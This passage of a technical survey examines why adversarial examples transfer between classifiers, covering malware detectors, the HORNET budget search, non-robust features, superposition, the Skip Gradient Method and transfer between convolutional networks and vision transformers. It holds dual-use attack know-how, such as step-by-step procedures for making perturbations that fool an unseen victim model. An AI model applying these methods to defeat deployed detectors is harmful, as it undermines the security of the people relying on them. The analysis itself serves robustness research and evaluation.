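At least one group of feature changes worked for 89% of the apps. On average, 42 groups fooled the source network, and about half of those (22) also fooled the victim. Flipping 10 random features did not raise either network's error, so ordinary damage to the input does not explain the result. However, Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced the data to features with a large influence on classification, which made the two networks especially likely to rely on the same ones. They also did not check that the altered apps would still run as malware.

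Demontis and colleagues also attacked malware detectors, adding up to 30 features to each app. Random forests resisted these attacks much better than they had resisted L2 attacks on digits. One tree in a digit forest labelled an image "8" if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack fooled it by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel, so it will probably cross a threshold like this in every tree, while an attack limited to a few features misses many trees. The two experiments also used different data, which may account for some of the difference.

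For photographs, heatmaps suggest that models can reach the same label from different parts of an image. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability via Component-Wise Transformation* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared six ImageNet models. On a picture of a snake, the belly contributed most to ResNet-18's label, while the head and tail contributed most to the label from Swin, a transformer. Changing thirty pixels on the belly might therefore have little effect on Swin. The heatmaps illustrate only a few images and show regions rather than derivatives for single pixels, so they make this failure to transfer plausible but don't show how common it is.

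### Overshooting on purpose

In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the confidence parameter κ, which sets the lead that the target class must reach, controls the overshoot. In a linear two-class model that gives the correct class a lead of m on the clean image, this means

$$s = 1+\frac{\kappa}{m}$$

On the toy image, "vertical" leads "horizontal" by 2. With κ = 3, the attack has to put "horizontal" ahead by 3, a change of 5 instead of 2, so the step is 2.5 times as long as one that only reaches the boundary. This is exactly the length needed to reach the boundary of a victim with ρ = 0.4 if that boundary is equally distant.

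κ is measured in score units, so the same value can mean very different things on two source models. If defensive distillation enlarges the clean lead from 2 to 200, κ = 3 takes the image only 1.5% past the boundary, and the attacker needs κ = 300 for the same overshoot. A comparison of transfer at equal κ is fair only if the models' scores have a similar scale.

Demontis and colleagues regarded the advantage of high-confidence examples as well established and used only attacks that maximise the loss within a budget. *HORNET* (Wu, Cinà and colleagues, 2025) compared such attacks with minimum-norm attacks on CIFAR-10, making examples on an undefended network and testing them on defended ones. Under L∞ distance, each of six minimum-norm attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, fooled the undefended network on every image, but none fooled any of the four defended networks below on more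 than 5.6% of images.

HORNET is a way to find how much overshoot each image needs. It requires the victim's labels:

1. Run a fixed-budget attack such as PGD on the source with a small ε and test the result on the victim.
2. If the victim is not fooled, double ε and run the attack again.
3. Once an example transfers, try budgets between the largest that failed and the smallest that worked.
4. After at most 20 queries to the victim, return the smallest example that fooled it.

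With ρ = 0.4 and equally distant boundaries, a search that starts at ε = r_s would fail at r_s and 2r_s, succeed at 4r_s, and then narrow the budget to about 2.5r_s. HORNET starts with attacks already designed to go well past the boundary and reduces their size, rather than taking a minimum-norm example and making it transferable.

Wu and colleagues also tested a simpler search over fixed budgets from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.02. The table gives success rates in per cent.

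| Defence of the victim | Six minimum-norm attacks | PGD with fixed steps | PGD with HORNET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | 0.4–0.9 | 66.8 | 98.9 |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 0.5–5.6 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Activation function that obscures gradients | 5.2–5.4 | 59.0 | 100 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 0–0.1 | 74.9 | 93.5 |

The minimum-norm attacks needed a median L∞ change of only 0.003 to 0.005 to fool the source. With fixed steps, PGD needed a median of 0.10 to fool the third victim and 0.24 to fool the fourth, or roughly 20 to 80 times as much. This is evidence that overshoot matters, but a change of 0.24 is nearly a quarter of the brightness range, and random noise of that size could also cause errors. The victims' defences are meant to move their boundaries further from the images, so the difference between source and victim should be smaller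 when both are undefended.

HORNET's success rates don't measure ordinary transfer, because the attacker succeeds if any one of 20 tries works, and the perturbation budget could grow to the full brightness range. The reported perturbation sizes are also hard to accept. HORNET's median for PGD is 0.003 on the third victim and 0.005 on the fourth. If so, the search with fixed steps, which used the same attack, should have succeeded at its first step, 0.02, on most images. The minimum-norm attacks' failure doesn't depend on these sizes, but Wu and colleagues did not test HopSkipJump.

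### How close are two models' boundaries?

In the linear example, an attack that follows the source's gradient reaches the victim's boundary after a distance of r_v / ρ. Tramèr and colleagues measured this distance by moving each MNIST test image in a fixed direction and recording where each of two models changed its label. For two fully connected networks, the source changed its label after an average L2 distance of 1.64 along its own adversarial direction. The distance at which the victim changed its label differed from the source's by 0.32 on average.

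Going 0.32 beyond the source's boundary corresponds to s = 1.2. This is enough when the victim's boundary is an average distance behind the source's, though many images will need more. The attack's budget of 5 was about three times the distance to the source's boundary, so it easily covered the gap. A minimum-norm attack on the same networks would have stopped before the victim's boundary whenever that boundary was further away than the source's.

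They also measured the distance to the boundary in the direction of images of other classes and of random points. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and furthest in the random one. In most cases, the gap between the two models' boundaries was smaller than the distance to either boundary. The gaps were much larger when a support vector machine was the source model. They attribute this to the way the support vector machine's software combined several two-class models.

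Tramèr and colleagues then asked how many different directions work on both models. If the budget is s times the distance to the source's boundary, a step crosses that boundary when its direction has a cosine of at least 1/s to the gradient. They prove that the largest number of mutually perpendicular directions meeting this requirement is

$$k=\lfloor s^2\rfloor$$

as long as the image has at least that many features. With s = 3 there are 9 such directions.

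| MNIST networks, L2 budget of 5 | Perpendicular directions that fool the source | Of these, also fool the victim | Random mixtures that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected networks | 44 | 25 | 99% | 89% |
| Two convolutional networks | 15 | 2 | 80% | 63% |

Random mixtures of the successful directions, with the same total length, have high success rates. This shows that adversarial examples fill a connected region of many dimensions rather than isolated points. When two models each have such a large region around an image, the regions are likely to overlap.

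The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions depends on the budget s, because halving s divides the number of dimensions k by four. The figure also comes from fully connected networks trained on digits, and the pair of convolutional networks shared only two dimensions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), the distance to the boundary likewise grows with each additional axis of the subspace, most steeply over the first few. An attack that stops at the nearest boundary point uses only the first of these directions, and a larger budget makes more of them available.

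### Directions that come from the data

Some perturbations need no source model. Tramèr and colleagues took images of 3s and 7s, computed the average 3 and the average 7, and shifted every image by an L2 distance of 4 towards the average of the other class. People could still read the digits easily, but the accuracy of every model fell.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
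| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Any accurate model for this task probably has to react to the difference between the class averages, so all of them are vulnerable to perturbations in that direction. Tramèr and colleagues prove a version of this for models that preserve the direction in their internal features. The convolutional network does not preserve it, and it was also the hardest to fool.

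A small change to the data can stop transfer. On unmodified images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. Two centre pixels were then given the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel alone predicts the label, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with an ordinary gradient attack and the quadratic one by reversing the signs of the two pixels, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. Two models can therefore be equally accurate and equally vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples, at least on data built for the purpose.

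### Predictive but fragile features

Why would models trained separately end up with similar gradients? Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the data contain patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They call these non-robust features. For labels y = ±1, a feature f(x) is useful if it is correlated with the label, and robust if it stays correlated when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation:

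$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]>0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Useful, non-robust features meet only the first condition. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it makes no distinction between them and robust features.

To see how this leads to transfer, suppose each class follows a Gaussian distribution. The first feature averages ±1, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the second averages ±0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical positive input, (1, 0.1), scores 1 + 4 = 5, and lowering the second feature by slightly more than 0.125 makes the score negative. Two models trained on separate samples will both learn weights close to 1 and 40, so their gradients are nearly parallel and the same perturbation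 fools both.

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Take a training image and choose another class as the target, either at random or by a fixed rule that always pairs the same two classes.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network output the target.
3. Label the result as the target class, so that a picture of a dog may now be labelled "cat".
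4. Train a new network on these images and test it on clean images with correct labels.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy in the last row, compared with 10% for guessing, must come from the faint patterns that the perturbations added. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify the dogs in the test set as cats. The faint patterns also occur in clean images, and a newly trained network can learn to use them.

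They also connected this result to transfer. They made a fixed-rule training set with a ResNet-50 and trained five architectures on it. The architectures that then had the highest accuracy on clean test images were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The theory predicts this pattern, but the experiment covered only five architectures, which differ in other ways that could affect both results.

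Two objections narrow the claim. Gabriel Goh pointed out that some robust features leak into the set with random targets, because the perturbation shifts them slightly towards the target. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this leakage accounts for only a small part of the accuracy and can't explain the fixed-rule result, where the robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer, and a new network learns nothing useful from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes. But Nakkiran's result fits their account of transfer, since his perturbations contained no features that another network could learn.

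Robust and non-robust features may also be less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) presents evidence that neural networks entangle the two, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to something recognisable. It also uses this relationship to make targeted examples that transfer between models, which would be difficult if the patterns were meaningless and specific to one network.

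### Overlapping features inside the network

Ilyas and colleagues explain which features an attack can exploit, but not how a network stores them. Recent research examines superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A network with two dimensions, for example, can store three features only as overlapping directions. If the directions are 120 degrees apart, raising one feature by 1 lowers the reading of each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can exploit this interference by making many small changes to apparently unrelated features.

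*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes from three experiments on toy models and a ResNet-18 that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the explanation to transfer. Correlations in the data limit how a network can arrange its features, and the arrangement determines which features interfere. Two networks trained on similar data may therefore arrange their features similarly and be vulnerable to the same perturbations. The paper presents superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary, so this explanation is compatible with the others.

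*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts. It uses an artificial data set in which the researchers chose which features were robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust features, and with fewer features to store, the network needed less superposition. This supports the distinction Ilyas and colleagues make between robust and non-robust features, though in natural images we don't know beforehand which features are which.

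*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how similar the adversarial sensitivity of real classifiers is, and found a similarity near zero unless both models had been adversarially trained. That is less than Ilyas and colleagues' account would suggest, since they expect any two models trained on similar data to learn similar non-robust features. Transfer with plain PGD followed the same pattern and was weak wherever the similarity was near zero. This agrees with the alignment formula, in which the effect on the victim shrinks as ρ does. Undefended models can still share adversarial examples, because even at an alignment of 0.1, a linear victim with an equally distant boundary is fooled once the perturbation is ten times the minimum for the source.

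## How architecture changes transfer

Adversarial examples usually transfer better between networks of similar design. How much better depends on the perturbation size and the attack, and some networks are easy to fool with examples from almost any source. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) was a large early comparison of 18 ImageNet networks from seven families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and Inception, which runs filters of several sizes side by side. Each network served as the source of attacks on the other 17, giving 306 pairs.

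### Eighteen ImageNet networks

For each pair, the procedure was as follows:

1. Take a common set of 1,000 random validation images and drop those that the source misclassifies.
2. Run the attack on the source.
3. Fit the results to the victim's input size by cropping the centre or adding a white border. Simply resizing the images weakened transfer considerably.
4. Count the share that the victim misclassifies, including examples that had failed on the source.

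The tests covered FGSM, I-FGSM, Carlini–Wagner and the elastic-net attack, which adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. FGSM's untargeted examples transferred at least as well as I-FGSM's. The elastic-net attack was far behind both, and Carlini–Wagner came last. Raising the confidence parameter κ improved transfer for elastic-net and Carlini–Wagner, but both still transferred less well than I-FGSM. Targeted examples transferred much less often than untargeted ones.

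Perturbation size probably accounts for much of this ranking. The main I-FGSM results use ε = 0.3, which on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is about 77 levels out of 255. Su and colleagues also measured how small a change I-FGSM needs to reach a random target class, and fitted a formula to six of the networks:

$$L_\infty\ \text{distance} \approx 0.062 + 0.029\,\ln(1-\text{accuracy})$$

This gives 0.026 for VGG-16, 0.018 for the 152-layer ResNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network in the study. A budget of 0.3 is therefore roughly 12 to 27 times the change needed to fool these networks directly, whereas Carlini–Wagner with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary.

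I-FGSM also transferred better with fewer iterations, which may have a similar cause. Each of its T steps changes a pixel's value by ε/T, up or down. If the gradient's sign flips between steps, some of these changes cancel and the pixel ends up less than ε from its original value. FGSM takes a single step, so it changes nearly every pixel by the full ε.

Ordinary errors inflate some of the transfer rates. The smallest MobileNet labels only 41.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 71.5% for VGG-16, so even without an attack it misclassifies at least 42% of the images that VGG-16 gets right. Su and colleagues repeated their robustness measurements on the 327 images that all 18 networks label correctly. Measuring transfer on the same images would have excluded these errors.

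VGG-16 and VGG-19 were the best sources for every attack. Su and colleagues suggest that the other designs developed from plain stacks of convolutional layers like VGG's, so perturbations made on VGG exploit something the others share. Perturbation size may also help explain the result for the Carlini–Wagner attack. According to a similar formula for L2 distance, the attack has to change an image about 1.6 times as much to fool VGG-16 as to fool the 152-layer ResNet, and larger perturbations are more likely to cross another network's decision boundary. But AlexNet required the largest changes and was not the best source, so perturbation size can't be the whole explanation.

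I-FGSM examples transferred well from VGG-16 to Inception-v2, but much less well from Inception-v2 to VGG. Within the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families, transfer between networks of different depths was close to 100%.

### The same questions at a smaller budget

Later ImageNet studies mostly use ε = 16/255, or about 0.063, which is roughly a fifth of 0.3. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran FGSM and ten-step PGD at this budget on 5,000 images that all their source models had labelled correctly. The table gives the percentage of images that the victim model misclassified.

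| Victim | ResNet-152, FGSM | ResNet-152, PGD | DenseNet-201, FGSM | DenseNet-201, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 49.9 | 57.6 |
| SENet-154 | 30.0 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Inception-v3 | 25.7 | 26.6 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.9 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

FGSM no longer has an advantage. With ResNet-152 as the source, FGSM and PGD are nearly equal on most victims, and with DenseNet-201 as the source, PGD does better on all four. The ranking from 2018 therefore seems to hold only for very large perturbations.

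The near-perfect transfer within families also depends on the conditions. In *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) made PGD examples on ResNet-50 with the same budget. These fooled ResNet-152 on only 54.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for VGG-16 and 43.2% for DenseNet-201, so the success rate was about ten percentage points higher within the family.

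Stronger attacks bring the family rate back up, but they raise the other rates too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, compared seven gradient attacks designed to transfer. Here are the weakest and the strongest of them, run on ResNet-50:

| Attack on ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GI-MI | 99.0 | 81.3 | 65.8 | 60.6 |
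| AFA (their own) | 99.9 | 97.9 | 95.1 | 89.5 |

With GI-MI, the other ResNet is 18 points easier to fool than VGG-19 and 38 points easier than Inception-v3, but with AFA the gaps shrink to 2 and 10 points. Having source and target models from the same family therefore helps an attacker most when the attack is weak.

### How gradients flow through skip connections

ResNets consist of residual blocks. Each block passes its input through a few convolutional layers, called the residual module, and then adds the unchanged input to the result:

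$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$$

The unchanged copy travels along the skip connection. To find the gradient with respect to the pixels, an attack works backwards through the network, and each block contributes a factor of 1 plus the derivative of its module. For three blocks,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_3}\left(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\right)$$

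Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each route back through the blocks. One route uses only skip connections, three pass through one module, three pass through two modules, and one passes through all three modules.

The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) of Wu and colleagues multiplies the derivative of each module by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1. A route through k modules is then scaled by γ^k, while the route along the skip connections keeps its full weight. If every module's derivative were simply 1, the shares of the gradient would be:

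| Modules on the route | γ = 1 (ordinary gradient) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 29.6% | 57.9% |
| 1 | 37.5% | 44.4% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 22.2% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

SGM changes only the direction in which the attack moves the image. The source model still computes the same scores and labels, and the extra multiplication adds almost no computation. The modified direction no longer raises the source's loss fastest, but this hardly affects attacks on the source itself. On ResNet-152, PGD succeeded on 99.9% of images with or without SGM.

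The idea came from a small experiment with I-FGSM on ResNet-18. Examples made with the ordinary gradient fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images. When the attack ignored the last two residual modules and followed only their skip connections, the rate rose to 62.1%. Wang and colleagues note that ignoring all the modules would lower the success rate, because it would leave too little information about the input.

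Wu and colleagues ran PGD on eight source models and tested the resulting adversarial examples on Inception-v3. SGM with γ = 0.5 raised transfer from all eight.

| Source | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2 | 28.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4 | 43.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 36.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0 | 38.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6 | 44.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7 | 57.4 |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9 | 60.5 |
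| DenseNet-201 | 36.0 | 65.5 |

The gains were similar on other victims. With DenseNet-201 as the source, the success rate rose from 57.6% to 82.7% on VGG-19 and from 39.8% to 72.0% on SENet-154. ResNets needed a stronger correction than DenseNets. With γ = 0.2, the success rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-v3 reached 57.2%. The best γ depended mainly on the source, so an attacker can tune it on another model they own before attacking the victim.

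### Are skip connections the cause?

Wu and colleagues conclude that more skip connections make a network's adversarial examples more transferable. The table supports this only in part. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 residual blocks, yet SGM's rates are 43.4% and 36.7%, and ResNet-101 does worse than ResNet-34 despite having 33 blocks. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only ResNets with the same type of block, but within each type, depth and accuracy increase along with the number of skip connections. They also point out that adversarial examples from DenseNets, which have many more skip connections, transfer better than those from any of the ResNets. DenseNets and ResNets differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the cause either.

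Without SGM, going from 18 to 152 layers raises the rate by only about three points. The older attacks transferred worse to VGG-19 from deeper ResNets, but deeper sources tended to do better against the deep networks SENet-154 and Inception-v3. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks of similar depth resemble each other.

"Skip Connections Matter" attributes the success of the Skip Gradient Method (SGM) to the information that skip connections carry. Early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, which different networks are likely to share, and later modules combine these patterns in ways more specific to each network. But SGM also improved FGSM when the attack was run on the source model itself. At a budget of 8/255, every source model was easier to fool with SGM's modified gradient than with the true one. The true gradient is the best direction only for very small steps, because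 the loss surface is curved. Part of SGM's benefit may therefore come from giving a more reliable direction over a larger step, which would help against any model.

The method also works without skip connections. Wang and colleagues extended it to Inception-v3, which has none. A typical Inception block splits into four parallel routes, and they multiply the gradient by γ for every convolutional layer on a route. Two of the routes have one such layer, one has two and one has three, so the factors are γ, γ, γ² and γ³. With γ = 0.6, PGD examples made on Inception-v3 fooled VGG-16 on 45.4% of images instead of 29.7%, and Inception-v4 on 44.9% instead of 29.6%. The improvement seems to come from favouring short routes through the network, and skip connections are one way to provide them.

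Wang and colleagues also prove a result for a single residual block with two inputs and two outputs, assuming a particular loss and several conditions on the block's derivatives. Under these assumptions, for some γ between 0 and 1, SGM's direction is at least as well aligned as the ordinary gradient with the direction that moves an image away from typical images of its class. Moving an image that way should work on many models, since they have all learned from similar data. The proof doesn't show which γ to choose or whether deep networks meet the conditions, so the measured gains are much better evidence for SGM than the proof.

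### Local filters and patches

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. In VGG, a filter in the first layer covers 3×3 pixels, and the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each into a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common version, divides a 224×224 image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. Self-attention then updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, using weights computed from their contents. A change in one corner can therefore affect every part of the internal representation after a single layer.

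A transformer and a convolutional network can reach the same label from different evidence, so we would expect their gradients to be less aligned than those of two convolutional networks. Wang and colleagues tested this by using PGD on two transformers, ConViT-B and TNT-S, and on Visformer-S, a hybrid that replaces several parts of a transformer with convolutional ones.

| Victim | From ResNet-50 | From Inception-v3 | From ViT-B |
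|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 45.0 | 29.7 | 16.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 54.5 | 13.8 | 8.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 43.2 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Inception-v4 | 13.7 | 29.6 | 7.6 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 12.4 | 26.2 | 5.8 |
| ConViT-B | 2.8 | 2.1 | 17.1 |
| TNT-S | 13.3 | 10.0 | 26.0 |
| Visformer-S | 8.8 | 5.8 | 7.3 |

In these results, adversarial examples transfer poorly between convolutional networks and transformers in both directions. Examples from the two convolutional sources rarely fool ConViT-B, while those from ViT-B fool it six to eight times as often. ViT-B is also the worst source for every convolutional victim.

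The low rates are partly ordinary error. All the source models labelled the 5,000 images correctly, but the victims may have misclassified some of them before any attack. ConViT-B's error without an attack can hardly be much above 2%, since that is its error on Inception-v3's examples. TNT-S's could be as high as about 10%, in which case Inception-v3's examples would have caused almost none of its errors.

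SGM helps transformers less than it helps ResNets. A transformer block has two skip connections, one around the attention layer and one around a small fully connected network. SGM weakens the gradient that passes through the attention layer and the network, rather than through the skip connections. This raised the success rate of attacks crafted on ViT-B from 16.3% to 21.0% against VGG-16 and from 17.1% to 22.7% against ConViT-B.

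### Is transfer easier from a transformer?

Zhang and colleagues tested transfer in both directions between Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16 with their seven attacks. Depending on the attack, examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 on 20% to 57% of images, while examples made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 on 67% to 84%. This agrees with the earlier CIFAR-10 result, in which HopSkipJump's examples transferred from the transformer CCT to VGG but not from VGG to CCT.

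It would be easy to conclude that transformers are unusually good sources. The other pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested suggest a different explanation.

| Source | Inception-v3 as victim | ResNet-101 as victim | VGG-19 as victim | ViT-B/16 as victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Direct attack | 60–88 | 68–92 | 20–57 |
| ResNet-50 | 61–90 | 98–100 | 81–98 | 17–49 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67–84 | 76–88 | 78–90 | Direct attack |

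With six of the seven attacks, examples from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 at least as often as those from ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a decent source for attacks on convolutional victims, but no better than a convolutional network of another family. It stands out as a victim because examples from all the convolutional sources transfer poorly to it.

The linear picture from the previous section fits this gap. In that picture, gradient alignment and ε are the same in both directions, so only the victims' distances to their decision boundaries can explain a difference. If ViT-B/16's boundary lies further from the images than Inception-v3's, examples will transfer more easily from ViT-B/16 to Inception-v3 than the other way. However, the picture ignores the smoothness of each source's loss, which could also differ between the two architectures. Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring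 each victim's distance to the boundary along the same transferred perturbations.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the two studies report very different transfer rates with ViT-B as the source. Zhang and colleagues' weakest attack transferred from ViT-B/16 to VGG-19 on 80% of images, and the lowest rate for any of the seven was 78%. Wang and colleagues used the same ε and report rates between 15% and 43% for the attacks they ran on ViT-B without SGM, although several of those attacks were also designed to transfer. With Inception-v3 as the source, the ranges overlap, at 68–92% for Zhang and colleagues and 28–74% for Wang and colleagues.

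Different attacks can explain some of this, but probably not all of it. The image sets, trained weights and handling of image sizes may also have differed. ViT-B takes 224×224 images and Inception-v3 takes 299×299, so examples made for one have to be resized for the other. Resizing can weaken a perturbation, but it can also raise the victim model's error on unaltered images. Running one study's examples on the other's models, along with unaltered images resized the same way, would help settle the matter.

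Results on two further victims suggest that the patches matter as well as the attention. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP divide the image into patches, as ViT does, but combine them with fully connected layers instead of attention. Examples from ViT-B/16 fooled MLP-Mixer on 89% to 97% of images and ResMLP on 96% to nearly 100%. Examples from Inception-v3 fooled them on 46–65% and 36–72%, respectively. Swin-T, a transformer that applies attention within small windows, was a less consistent source, at 67–93% and 69–98%, which is close to its 72–95% on VGG-19. Attention in the source therefore isn't enough to make examples transfer much better to patch-based victims than to others, as those from ViT-B/16 do.

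### The medical-imaging figures

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher transfer between transformers than between convolutional networks. The study tested seven attacks at five perturbation sizes on chest X-rays and images of tissue, skin and retinas. The average transfer rate was 91.1% to 93.4% for pairs of transformers and 72.0% to 82.4% for pairs of convolutional networks.

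The experiments tested adversarial examples made for the three transformers only against other transformers, and those made for the four convolutional networks only against other convolutional networks. The figures therefore can't show whether a transformer's examples would fool a convolutional network used in a hospital.

Even within each group, the success rates probably have little to do with transfer. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and did not train them further on the medical images. A network that has never learned to distinguish skin lesions will mislabel most of them even without an attack. Random guessing would be wrong on 89% of the tissue images, 86% of the skin images and 80% of the retina images. These error rates are close to the reported success rates.

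The effect of perturbation size supports the same conclusion. When the allowed change, ε, was made 16 times as large, from 2/255 to 32/255, the average transfer rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. The rate would stay flat if most of the images were misclassified before the attack. This explanation fits the set-up better than that of Curl and colleagues, who take the result as evidence that success rate and perturbation size measure different aspects of an attack.

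The rates also depend almost entirely on the victim. ResNet-50 misclassified 72.0% to 73.5% of the examples from the other networks, and Inception-v3 misclassified 81.2% to 82.4%, regardless of the source. The six attacks that used a single source all had average transfer rates between 80.5% and 81.4%, though they range from one-step FGSM to much more elaborate methods. In the ImageNet studies, by contrast, changing the source or the attack often changed the rate by tens of percentage points.

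The seventh attack combined gradients from all the source models in a group and reached 92.3%. Every network in a group served as both source and victim, so the combination seems to have included the victim, which would make this partly a direct attack. Accuracy on the unaltered medical images would show how much of each figure could be due to the attacks.

### Victims without gradients

Adversarial examples can also transfer between a neural network and a model that has no useful gradient. Intrusion-detection systems often use decision trees, which compare one feature at a time with a threshold. A tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so gradient alignment has no meaning. An attacker can still make examples on a neural network and try them on the tree. They succeed if the perturbation crosses thresholds that change the tree's prediction.

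The four-pixel classifier shows how transfer can fail. It labels the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) "vertical" and switches to "horizontal" when pixel 2 becomes brighter than pixel 3. Suppose the victim is a small decision tree that outputs "horizontal" only if pixel 2 is above 0.48 and pixel 3 is below 0.42.

| Example made on the classifier | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Tree's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 step to just past the boundary | 0.45 | 0.45 | Vertical |
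| L2 step 1.8 times as long | 0.49 | 0.41 | Horizontal |
| JSMA's single-pixel rule | 1 | 0.5 | Vertical |

The longer L2 step works because it moves both pixels far enough. JSMA makes a much larger change but leaves pixel 3 unchanged, so it never passes the tree's second test.

HopSkipJump needs only labels, so an attacker can also run it on the tree and try the result on the network. If the attack finds the nearest adversarial image, it stops with pixel 2 at about 0.48 and pixel 3 at about 0.42, and the original classifier also labels this image "horizontal". But if the tree had a single test, whether pixel 2 is above 0.42, HopSkipJump would raise that pixel by just over 0.02 and stop, which wouldn't change the classifier's label. Trees can have thresholds very close to ordinary inputs, and a minimum-norm attack on such a tree produces perturbations much too small to change a neural network's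 label.

The NSL-KDD experiment with nine kinds of classifier doesn't show how often either case occurs in real traffic, because the researchers ran each attack directly on the victim model. A useful transfer test would need to start from connections that both models label correctly and change only the features an attacker controls.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

In the PGD results of Wang and colleagues, the best source for all five victims that share a family with one of the three sources is the one from their own family. ResNet-50 is the best source for ResNet-152, Inception-v3 for Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2, and ViT-B for ConViT-B and TNT-S. Visformer-S is a transformer by name, but ResNet-50 fools it slightly more often than ViT-B does, which makes sense given the convolutional parts of Visformer-S.

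Similarity is much worse at predicting the transfer rate itself. Adversarial examples made on ViT-B fool VGG-16 on 16.3% of images and ConViT-B on 17.1%, although VGG-16 has almost nothing in common with a transformer, because VGG-16 is easy to fool. Predicting the rate therefore requires knowing both how similar the models are and how easily the victim model changes its label.

Su and colleagues propose identifying a hidden model's architecture by sending it adversarial examples made on several model families and seeing which work best. At best, this method finds the closest match among the models the attacker already has. With the three sources above, it would correctly identify ResNet-152 as a ResNet, but it would also identify VGG-16 as a ResNet because no VGG network is among the sources.

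A model's owner can underestimate the risk of transfer by testing only with sources from other architecture families. If ConViT-B's owner tested it only with adversarial examples from ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, they would measure an error of 2% to 3% and might conclude that transfer is a minor threat. An attacker using ViT-B as the source would reach 17%, or 23% with SGM. A sensible test uses sources from several families, including the victim's own, and reports the worst result as well as the average.

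Zhang and colleagues give a more formal link between similarity and transfer. Rewritten for the ordinary loss, which an attack tries to raise, their inequality says that near an adversarial example the victim's average loss is at least

$$\ell_s - \Psi - D$$

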